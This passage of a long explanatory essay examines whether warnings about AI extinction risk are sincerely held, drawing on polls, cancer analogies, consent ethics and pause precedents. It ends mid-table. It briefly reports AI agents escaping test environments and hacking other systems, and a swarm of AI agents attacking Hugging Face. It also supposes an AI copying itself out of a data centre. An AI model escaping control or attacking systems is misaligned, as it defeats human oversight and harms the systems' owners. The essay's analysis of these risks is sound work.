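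The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would apply only once a company brought a model to market, and a system dangerous enough to escape during development could cause harm before then.

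Some American states have binding rules too. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the developer has to notice the danger first, and the law doesn't require anyone to shut the system down.

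### Which steps are still empty

| Step | Action by early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Warnings from researchers and company leaders, Sanders's speech, Stop AI's protests | No |
| Resignation | Coxon and Robinson | No |
| Outside testing | Evaluators inside Anthropic, auditors due at six companies, EU power to evaluate models | Only the EU power |
| Emergency plans and drills | US hotline with China, duties to report incidents | Only the reporting duties |
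| Pause tied to a trigger | OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic's training delay and limits on release | No |
| International halt | None | No |
| Ban | A bill in Congress | No |

The international halt is the only step that has not gone beyond discussion, and governments have not begun to build the off switch that would make it possible. The ban has been written but not put into effect. Emergency planning is the most surprising gap, because it is cheap and doesn't require anyone to give up AI's benefits. In 2023 Miotti proposed a drill to time how long it would take to stop a training run, and there is no public record of any government holding one.

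Anthropic's delay is listed in the row for pauses, but it fits only loosely because nothing triggered it and it applies to one training run at one company. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale is the closest thing to a compulsory pause, but the Commission has not used it against a leading model, and it would not stop development elsewhere.

### Are gradual steps a half-measure?

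Many people who take the risk seriously think that governments and companies should respond in stages, taking the more burdensome steps only if the evidence supports them. Amodei holds a version of this view, and the World Internet Conference's scheme reflects it. Supporters can point out that doctors treat most cancers this way, and that a family doctor who refers a patient for tests instead of ordering chemotherapy is still taking the disease seriously.

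Early steps also make later ones possible. Governments can't enforce a pause until they can find the relevant data centres and judge whether a model is dangerous, and they learn to do both through testing and incident reports. Bostrom warns that halting too early could also make people unwilling to accept another halt. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, would build the means of stopping before asking anyone to stop.

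Lifland rejects this approach as too slow. He thinks learning how to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone cannot make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would restart development, but as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is also conditional, but he would pause without first waiting for the evidence that others would wait for.

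Lifland also doubts that anyone can apply the conditions reliably. He expects a regulator's decision about whether a model is too dangerous to train to be a contested judgement call, because the science of measuring such risks is immature. He would still give governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own products. Amodei wants a defined legal process to keep such decisions from being arbitrary or secret, but a fair process doesn't help much if regulators can't detect the danger with the tests they have.

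A conditional step is a serious response if someone has decided beforehand what would trigger the next step and has the authority to take it. The space agencies and astronomers who dealt with asteroid 2024 YR4 had decided in advance when to reconsider and what would prompt another notice. The White House Accord has dates but no published danger sign that would trigger stronger steps. OpenAI's August pause had a danger sign, but no outside body could require the pause.

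Timing matters just as much. The "pandemic emergency" tier that COVID-19 prompted took more than five years to come into force. If AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, governments have about a year to complete the missing steps, and a gradual approach would have to move much faster than it did for pandemics. If such AI is decades away, they have time to take the steps in order.

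## Does calm behaviour show disbelief? Surveys, experiments and the argument from conduct

People who believe in a danger can have many reasons to stay calm. Even people with symptoms of cancer often wait months before seeing a doctor. This weakens the argument from conduct, according to which hardly anyone believes AI is dangerous, since most people who have warned about it, and most who heard them, still go to work as usual.

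### The case against the researchers

Wennerberg complains mostly about tone. He thinks Evan Hubinger's post about extinction reads like an announcement that many Anthropic employees are fans of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In a long, carefully qualified post in November 2026, another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI disrupting normal life within a year, because people would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, wondered what kind of mind expects an apocalypse and responds by writing such a post.

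In a resignation post quoted by TheWrap, Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, explained why people who believe AI could kill everyone are still building it. Coxon wrote that many OpenAI employees "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand it well but think that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build it first. Coxon thus partly agrees with the critics about OpenAI but disagrees with them about Anthropic.

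Outsiders can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics suspect hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale*, takes Anthropic's employees at their word and trusts them less for it. He writes that people willing to risk mass death for their vision of the future are "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. If Newport is right, proving that the employees are sincere would not help their case much.

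Wennerberg's comparison also makes the calm look stranger than it is. Wennerberg imagines a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction next year, but Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent over the next decade, which at the low end is about 1 percent a year. An American man in his late fifties has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying within the year, and people don't take his going to work as a sign that he disbelieves this. Shlegeris's estimate is much closer to Wennerberg's scenario, although it includes wars and other disasters that many people would survive.

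The researchers may also be less calm than they look. In a passage quoted by the forum user areoform, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon later told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. This is one former employee's account, and rural property would offer little protection against superintelligence. But if the account is accurate, some of the people critics accuse of disbelief are already acting as if they were frightened.

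The critics have some good evidence. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee of an AI safety organisation admits they had a p(doom) of 5 to 15 percent "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without really believing it. That changed when a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face. A person can evidently work on AI safety, state a probability in good faith, and still not feel that the danger is real.

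The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) described the opposite case, in which visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble when they step onto it, even though they know it will hold them. Gendler called this automatic reaction an "alief", to distinguish it from a belief. An AI researcher may believe in a danger without having the alief that would make them tremble. The researcher's estimate could still be the best one available, even if critics who define belief by how people feel and behave would say that the researcher does not truly believe it.

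### What people tell pollsters

The case against the public usually starts with an October 2025 survey by YouGov for Yahoo, which asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true at some point in the future (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Twenty percent thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 34 percent thought it somewhat likely (53 percent combined, because of rounding). Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent had found them helpful.

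The published totals guarantee only that about 2 percent of adults both expect AI to destroy humanity and are satisfied chatbot users. Only 58 percent had ever used a chatbot, so satisfied users made up about 49 percent of all adults. The share who expected AI to destroy humanity was 53 percent, and the two figures add up to 102 percent. The real overlap is probably much larger, but even that would be weak evidence of disbelief, because a person who fears superintelligence can consistently use today's chatbots. Hubinger himself considers the risk from present models low.

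Three polls in 2026 covered related questions. Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. According to SmarterArticles, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* in mid-September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

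| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity at some point | 53% likely |
| Jain, June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Advanced AI someday destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

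SmarterArticles treats the September figures as evidence that belief rose after the warnings. Belief may have risen, but these polls can't show that, because people can see a "moderate risk" of something, or be concerned about it, while thinking it unlikely. When Quinnipiac repeated an earlier question in September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

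Many of these answers are probably not firm convictions. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14 percent must have said both that AI will probably destroy humanity and that it will probably never be smarter than people. Both could be true, since an AI less intelligent than people could start a nuclear war, but few respondents are likely to have had that in mind. The question also had no "not sure" option. People seem quite willing to call the end of humanity likely when a pollster suggests a cause. In an older YouGov poll, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent said the same of an act of God.

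### What they name as important

Pollsters get very different results when they ask about priorities. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the United States. Twenty-eight percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration, and fewer than 0.5 percent the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI.

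Cancer and other diseases also came in below 0.5 percent. Cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans every year, and people know it is deadly. When asked to name the country's most important problem, they seem to think of what politicians are arguing about or failing to do. A low ranking for AI is therefore poor evidence that people don't believe in the danger.

Gallup's July survey also came before the September warnings. By the midterm elections in November, AI had become an issue in some campaigns, but Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. EconoTimes reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in a survey before the vote. SmarterArticles adds that AI was not among the 16 worries Gallup measured in March, but this is little evidence of public opinion because respondents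 could not choose an answer that wasn't listed.

The Argument's poll is more useful because it reports both answers from the same voters. In it, 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, and about 2 percent did both. Voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two only slightly more often than other voters did (about one in 14, compared with about one in 18).

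Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives, and expects opinion to change quickly if they do. He compares this to abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right, but did not show how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court ended it.

Most Americans support measures to address AI risk when pollsters propose them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent of respondents to an October poll chose "too fast", and that about eight in ten thought it very or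 extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These people are worried enough to support rules, but few of them have done anything to get the rules passed. The largest protest specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, according to its organisers.

### How much can calm behaviour prove?

Under Bayes' rule, how far evidence should change someone's mind about a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the argument from conduct, the claim is that a researcher believes AI might kill everyone, and the evidence is that the researcher behaves calmly.

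Imagine 200 researchers, of whom 100 believe in the danger and 100 do not. Suppose 60 percent of the believers behave calmly, and so do 90 percent of the non-believers, a few of whom are anxious about something else. That makes 60 calm believers and 90 calm non-believers. A critic who meets one of these 150 calm people should put the chance that they are a believer at 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. In symbols:

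(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4

The calm behaviour is evidence of disbelief, as the critic says, but it lowers the probability of belief only from 50 to 40 percent. To get much lower, the critic has to show that believers are rarely calm:

| Share of believers who behave calmly | Chance that a calm researcher believes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% |
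| 10% | 10% |

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument depends on the left-hand column, which critics usually fill in by imagining how they would feel. Wennerberg does this openly, writing that most people would be out of their minds. But fear usually fades with familiarity, so the reaction of someone who has just learned of a danger is a poor guide to how someone who has worked on it for ten years would feel.

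The starting point of 50 percent is also arguable. Hubinger publicly agreed with a departing employee that his own company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which an insincere person would be unlikely to volunteer. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them. Someone who starts at 80 percent should drop only to 73 percent after observing the calm.

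Personal sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of what someone believes than calm behaviour. Suppose one in 20 believers would resign publicly over the danger, but only one in 200 non-believers would, perhaps to promote a new company. Believers are then ten times as likely to resign this way, so a resignation should raise a 50 percent probability of belief to 91 percent. Coxon's resignation is good evidence of Coxon's beliefs, but much weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

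In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely. Most of them, 25 percent of all voters, did not put AI in their top two issues. Since 94 percent of all voters left AI out of their top two, the share of that group who thought extinction likely was 25 out of 94, or 26.6 percent, which is almost the same as the share of voters overall. Giving AI a low priority is therefore almost no evidence of how a voter would answer the question on extinction.

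A critic can instead take this result as evidence that an opinion with so little effect on people's priorities was never really a belief. This is a fair criticism of an answer someone gives a pollster in five seconds. It is less convincing when applied to researchers who have changed careers because of the danger, even if they discuss it calmly.

### Why believers might stay calm

Wennerberg offers trained composure as one explanation for this calm. Safety researchers belong to a community that admires measured thought, and they see keeping a cool head as part of taking the danger seriously. Surgeons and pilots learn the same discipline. When geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York in January 2009, its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, understood the danger but told air traffic control in an even voice that the plane would be in the Hudson.

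But Sullenberger was also landing the plane. Composure can explain why researchers write careful posts, and it may explain why those who work on alignment don't look frightened, but not why others keep making AI more capable. Pilots also practise emergency procedures in simulators, whereas AI researchers have never rehearsed what to do about a superintelligence.

Wennerberg also suspects that some people may enjoy the idea of an apocalypse a little, because they can see themselves as heroes in a battle against machines. This guess would be very hard to test. Even if it is right, it would not show disbelief, since people can be excited by a danger they know is real, as some soldiers are.

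The race logic that Coxon described at Anthropic explains more of what the companies do. But someone who only wanted money and status would also keep building, so continued building can't distinguish the two motives. A better test is whether they support limits that would bind their own company along with its rivals, because someone racing only out of fear of the others should welcome a way to stop. Amodei has asked for such laws, and SmarterArticles reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each publicly endorsed his September call for slower progress. These statements are easy to make, however, and a leading company might benefit from a rule that stopped others catching up. Lobbying for a law that would clearly hurt their own business would be more persuasive.

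Most members of the public are not in a race, but they may not see anything useful to do. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's warning left people anxious without telling them what to do about it. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar point in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* by using a comparison with cancer. It warns that when people finally accept the danger, it can feel like being told that they will die early and can do nothing about it. The comparison is used here to explain why people do nothing, not to criticise them for it.

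People act on AI when they have an obvious way to affect the outcome. According to EconoTimes, 72 percent of Americans in one poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Residents know who will decide and when, and they can go to a planning meeting and sometimes stop construction. Superintelligence has no equivalent meeting, and although PauseAI recommends writing letters, donating and protesting, one letter is much less likely to change the result.

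Some people are probably waiting for others to act first. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 left to report the smoke. Another ten students each sat with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of those ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept writing. Many of them later said they had decided the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour.

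In that experiment, the students concluded from the actors' calm that there was no danger, although the actors' behaviour contained no information about the smoke. People who look around to see whether anyone else is worried about AI can make the same mistake, and their own calm then reassures the next person. The result slightly supports the critics, because most of the students who stayed put really had stopped believing that there was a fire. But the students were wrong to treat the calm around them as evidence, and the argument from conduct relies on the same inference.

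### Patients who wait

Avoidance may also explain some of the calm. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, who was slow to accept warnings about AI, as saying "I didn't want to think too much about it". He found it hard to admit that his life's work might be dangerous. PauseAI also says that survivors of the World Trade Center attack on 11 September 2001 waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and that about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.

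Cancer patients are the most relevant test of the comparison's assumption that people act quickly when their lives are at risk, and many of them delay. Forbes and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,999 people in England recently diagnosed with one of 15 cancers. About 21 percent had waited more than three months after noticing a symptom before they saw a doctor. The share was 8 percent for breast cancer, 37 percent for rectal cancer and 44 percent for prostate cancer.

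These delays can be dangerous. Richards and colleagues (1999) reviewed 87 studies of breast cancer and found that five-year survival was 12 percentage points lower among women who waited three months or more between symptoms and treatment than among women who waited less. A slow-growing tumour can seem less worrying at first but still be harmful.

The reasons patients gave Forbes and her colleagues partly support the critics. Twenty-eight percent had not recognised their symptom as serious, and these patients were about twice as likely to delay. Patients who worried about what the doctor might find were also more likely to delay, but fewer than 6 percent mentioned this worry. Patients were therefore calm more often because they did not see the danger than because calm helped them cope with it. However, people may be less willing to admit fear in a questionnaire, and every patient was recalling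 their reasons after a diagnosis.

People rarely think of cancer even when they have its warning signs. Whitaker and colleagues (2014) asked people aged 50 and over about their recent health without saying that the study was about cancer. Of the 1,724 who replied, 915 had had at least one recognised warning sign in the past three months, such as a persistent cough or an unexplained lump, and only 20 of them suggested cancer as a possible cause. Most of those who did not suggest cancer were right, because these symptoms usually have a harmless explanation.

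A cancer diagnosis changes how people behave. Most accept treatment, although Johnson and colleagues (2018) found 281 American patients with curable cancers who had chosen alternative medicine instead and died at about two and a half times the rate of similar patients who had standard treatment. A diagnosis confirms a vague worry and comes with a doctor, an appointment and a plan. The public has had nothing like that for AI. An ordinary person who hears Hubinger's estimate is more like someone with a persistent cough who has heard that it could be serious, but feels fine and is busy.

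The cancer comparison therefore assumes a rather idealised patient. Real patients often hesitate, but their hesitation does not make the tumour less dangerous or treatment less worthwhile.

### Do comparisons change what people do?

People who compare AI to cancer usually hope it will make listeners act. Experiments on how to talk about cancer suggest that a frightening comparison can backfire. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *The War on Prevention*, tested the common description of cancer as an enemy to fight. In one experiment, people read about bowel cancer in either war language or more neutral terms, then rated how willing they were to take various steps to prevent it. Those who read the war version were less willing to limit things they enjoyed, such as alcohol and red meat.

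The researchers' explanation is that people fight an enemy by attacking it, and eating fewer sausages doesn't feel like an attack. In further experiments, Hauser and Schwarz (2020) found that battle metaphors made cancer treatment seem more difficult and made people more fatalistic about prevention, but no more inclined to see a doctor promptly about a worrying symptom. These studies measured intentions, and people who say they will drink less may not do it.

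A war metaphor can also have the opposite effect. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave about 3,000 Americans a short article that described efforts on climate change as a war, a race or an issue. Readers of the war version felt more urgency than readers of the race version and were more willing to save energy. So the effect of a comparison probably depends on which of its features people carry over. Associating cancer with early detection might increase support for testing AI, while associating it with a hopeless prognosis might lead to the fatalism that PauseAI describes.

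No published experiment seems to have tested the cancer comparison on AI risk. The closest large study, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested warnings of extinction in general, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about the immediate harms. Participants remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

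The experimental results contradict the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from real problems. They don't show that the headlines would lead anyone to write to a politician, because the experiments measured opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction will not build the public movement that AI safety needs, and that campaigners should lead with concrete harms instead. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives similar advice. The polls are consistent with this, since many voters already call extinction likely and do nothing about it. But a campaign about job losses or deepfakes may win laws on those problems that would not necessarily make superintelligence any safer.

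### Would real believers turn to violence?

The bluntest version of the argument from conduct is that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centres, because a true believer would consider almost any crime justified to save eight billion lives. People usually say this to mock the researchers rather than to recommend violence.

A few people have threatened or attempted violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man for allegedly throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by one of the founders of Stop AI. No attack took place. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence,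 and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

Such cases are extremely rare compared with the number of people who say they expect a catastrophe. If 53 percent of American adults think AI will probably destroy humanity, that is about 140 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Even if only one in a thousand of them truly means it, there have been only a handful of attacks among 140,000 believers. Believers are then almost as likely as non-believers to be nonviolent, so by Bayes' rule, nonviolence is almost no evidence of what someone believes. Similarly, many people expected a nuclear war during the Cold War, but hardly any of them tried to kill the people who built the bombs.

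Most believers have the same moral objections to violence as everyone else, and expecting a disaster doesn't oblige them to think that anything is permitted to prevent it. Uncertainty gives them another reason, since somebody with a p(doom) of 10 percent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe is coming, in which case killing a researcher would prevent nothing.

Violence would also be very unlikely to work. Companies keep copies of their models in many places, the methods for building them are widely known, and other researchers would replace anyone who was killed. An attack would probably bring the companies public sympathy and police protection, make their work more secretive, and make it easier to dismiss everyone who worries about AI as a dangerous fanatic. In the formula for when a pause is worthwhile, the share of the risk that a bombing would remove is close to zero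 and may be negative. A clear-thinking person who believed in the danger would therefore have strong practical reasons to avoid violence, even without any moral ones. PauseAI and Stop AI both commit their members to peaceful methods.

Critics sometimes point to Eliezer Yudkowsky as an exception. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he wrote that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. He has repeatedly opposed attacks by individuals. People can reasonably find his proposal alarming, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. But someone can consistently and sincerely believe that governments should use force to enforce a law while refusing to use force themselves.

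## Who is the patient, who is the doctor, and is there a treatment?

A cancer patient decides about one body, usually on the advice of a doctor who had no part in causing the disease, and chooses among treatments that other patients have already tried. Critics of the comparison say AI policy differs on each of these points. They add that a tumour grows by itself, whereas AI advances only because people keep building it.

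### Consent for eight billion people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, who say no. Häggström points out that Sam Altman was about to release GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people it might endanger. GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but people could still object to being put at risk without being asked, just as the passengers could if the driver had jumped anyway and landed safely.

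In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks of a treatment agrees to it and is free to refuse. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't work for a whole society. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large project, including a global pause. If a majority decides, the minority bears the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The American midterms of November 2026 came closer to this than earlier elections, but people outside the United States had no vote.

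Voters would also need to know how the risk adds up across successive models. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction for the benefits advanced AI could offer. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49 percent.

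Doctors can sometimes treat people who have not consented. If a patient arrives unconscious and bleeding heavily, surgeons may operate at once. The details differ between countries, but this emergency exception generally applies only if:

- the patient cannot make a decision;
- waiting would risk death or serious harm;
- nobody with authority to decide for the patient is available in time;
- the doctors know of no earlier refusal.

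Doctors may do only what the emergency requires, and they presume the patient would have agreed. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman*, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman despite a card in her purse saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but in 1990 an appeal court upheld her $20,000 in damages.

A government might invoke the same exception to impose a pause, and a company might invoke it to build superintelligence before a more reckless rival does. But unlike an unconscious patient, the public can vote and refuse, and many people have already told pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A surgeon operates for the patient's benefit, whereas a pause would deprive some people of income or medical progress partly to protect others. Companies have an even weaker claim, because no voter or court appointed them to decide for anyone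 and they would profit from building superintelligence. When an emergency treatment is experimental, as both superintelligence and a pause would be, US rules require researchers to consult the local community and publicise the study before enrolling patients without consent.

Governments have legal powers of their own and don't need the medical exception. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court let a city fine a man five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. The court held that a legislature may limit one person's liberty to protect others, without presuming that he would have agreed. Voters can replace a legislature that goes too far. The medical exception is a reasonable model only for a very short emergency. If an AI system were copying itself out of a data centre, officials could cut the power first and consult the public's representatives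 afterwards.

People who want a pause can be accused of imposing their choice on everyone too. They have a good answer, which is that voters can end a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse an extinction. The answer is incomplete, because deaths from cancer during a pause are irreversible too. Still, it makes a short pause easier to justify than a launch when not everyone has had a say.

Part of the comparison holds despite the consent objection. Someone who would endure months of illness to remove a 10 percent risk of death has a reason to vote for a costly policy that would remove an equal risk. But their willingness to suffer doesn't entitle them to impose the policy on people who would choose differently.

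### Warnings from people who sell AI

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people making the technology know best. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Ball objects to this framing more than to the probabilities, so another expert's p(doom) would not answer his objection.

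Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how a sincere warning can also work as a sales pitch. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and they need people to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio writes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about AI destroying the world generate press coverage and impress investors, and sees the companies themselves as the greater threat.

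Sellers normally play down a danger. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes caused cancer, because the danger did not make cigarettes any better to smoke. The critics' theory that warnings about AI are advertising is plausible only because the same abilities could make a system both dangerous and useful. Even then, it does not explain every warning. Tart (2026), in *AI Can Kill You*, reports that about 90 of the roughly 350 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus concern dangers, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue them for leaving any out.

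Alexander replied in October 2026 that all the theories about a corporate plot are clearly false. He gave two main kinds of evidence:

- **Unaffiliated experts agree.** Academics made up most of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which found widespread concern about extinction, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Some insiders also gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.
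- **The warnings are older than the companies.** Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of a race between companies.

This is strong evidence against a plot, since no one in 2013 could have planned marketing for companies that did not exist yet. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, so a financial interest in AI doesn't reliably lead people to warn about it.

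His evidence about independent experts is weaker than he suggests. He counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton began his public warnings just after leaving Google. University researchers may also have absorbed the industry's framing of the subject, as Ball would expect. Outsiders also disagree with one another. Marcus rejects the claim that AI will soon kill everyone, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks talk of doom may be counterproductive.

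Alexander's reply also leaves the most careful version of the charge unanswered. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He objects that the risk becomes the reason to build, which is the race logic that Coxon described at Anthropic. Amodei's early warnings show that he was sincere about the danger, but not that he was unbiased when he later decided to respond by founding a company. Alexander's own account of OpenAI helps the critics, because he writes that Amodei led a faction there that put safety first and that the faction that put business first usually won.

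Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors tend to favour the treatments they provide, so second opinions matter. In a survey of American specialists about prostate cancer that had not spread (Fowler et al., 2000), 93 percent of urologists, who perform the surgery, preferred it, while 72 percent of radiation oncologists thought radiotherapy was just as good. *Claude, I have low-risk prostate cancer*, by the physician Glyn Elwyn (2026), tells the story of Howard, a 72-year-old whose urologist offered him surgery, radiation or monitoring. The urologist mentioned the good results of his own robot-assisted operations, but also arranged for Howard to see another specialist.

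None of this is evidence against Howard's cancer diagnosis. The pathologist who examines a biopsy has no stake in which treatment the patient chooses, so a patient can reasonably trust the diagnosis more than the surgeon's advice. There is no biopsy for AI risk, but many of the people who warn about it own no shares in an AI company. The companies' financial interest is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but a much better reason to doubt their claim that it is safest for them to build superintelligence first.

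### A treatment without trials

A patient who agrees to chemotherapy can rely on trials in which some patients received it and others did not. No government has paused AI development, so there are no comparable results for a pause.

Genetics offers a partial precedent for pausing research. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and they resumed most of the work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But the geneticists did not have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The experiments also turned out to be much safer than many had feared, so the halt may not have prevented any harm.

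Urgency once led doctors to adopt a breast cancer treatment before there was good evidence that it worked. In the 1980s oncologists began giving some women with advanced disease enough chemotherapy to destroy their bone marrow, then restoring it with cells stored beforehand. Ordinary doses shrank tumours, so it was plausible that larger ones would kill more of the cancer, and the first patients seemed to live longer than expected. Women who had no time to wait demanded the treatment, and in 1993 a California jury ordered an insurer to pay $89 million for refusing to cover it for Nelene Fox, who had died earlier that year. Tens of thousands of women had the procedure. Antman and colleagues (1997) found that 22 percent of patients treated in 1989 died within 100 days, though by 1995 the figure had fallen to 5 percent.

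Because women could get high-dose chemotherapy outside a trial, few wanted to join one and risk being assigned ordinary chemotherapy. One American trial took seven years to recruit its patients. Stadtmauer and colleagues (2000) finally reported that 32 percent of the women in the high-dose group were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of those who had ordinary chemotherapy. The gap may have been due to chance, but the harsher treatment had no large benefit. The early results had looked good partly because doctors had selected women fit enough to survive the treatment.

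Some arguments for AI regulation have the same form as the argument for high-dose chemotherapy: people must try a terrible measure because the outlook is even worse without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to this reasoning in a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, and a high p(doom) is not evidence that a particular measure works.

Advocates of a pause can reply that continuing to develop AI is also an experiment, because nobody has tested superintelligence either. Doctors do sometimes offer an unproven drug to a dying patient who has run out of proven ones. The lack of trials does count against both courses. Governments can also test parts of a pause in advance. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a guest who favours a moratorium calls verification the main obstacle and suggests physical inspections, chips that report their location, and matched cuts in computing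 power. Two countries could try all three on a few data centres without halting AI development. The comparison with chemotherapy exaggerates how much anyone knows about a pause, but there may still be good reason to try one if no proven alternative exists.

### What a pause might cost

Besides delaying AI's benefits, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. The dangers depend on who imposes the pause and what would end it. He compares three kinds:

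| Kind of pause | When it ends | Main dangers |
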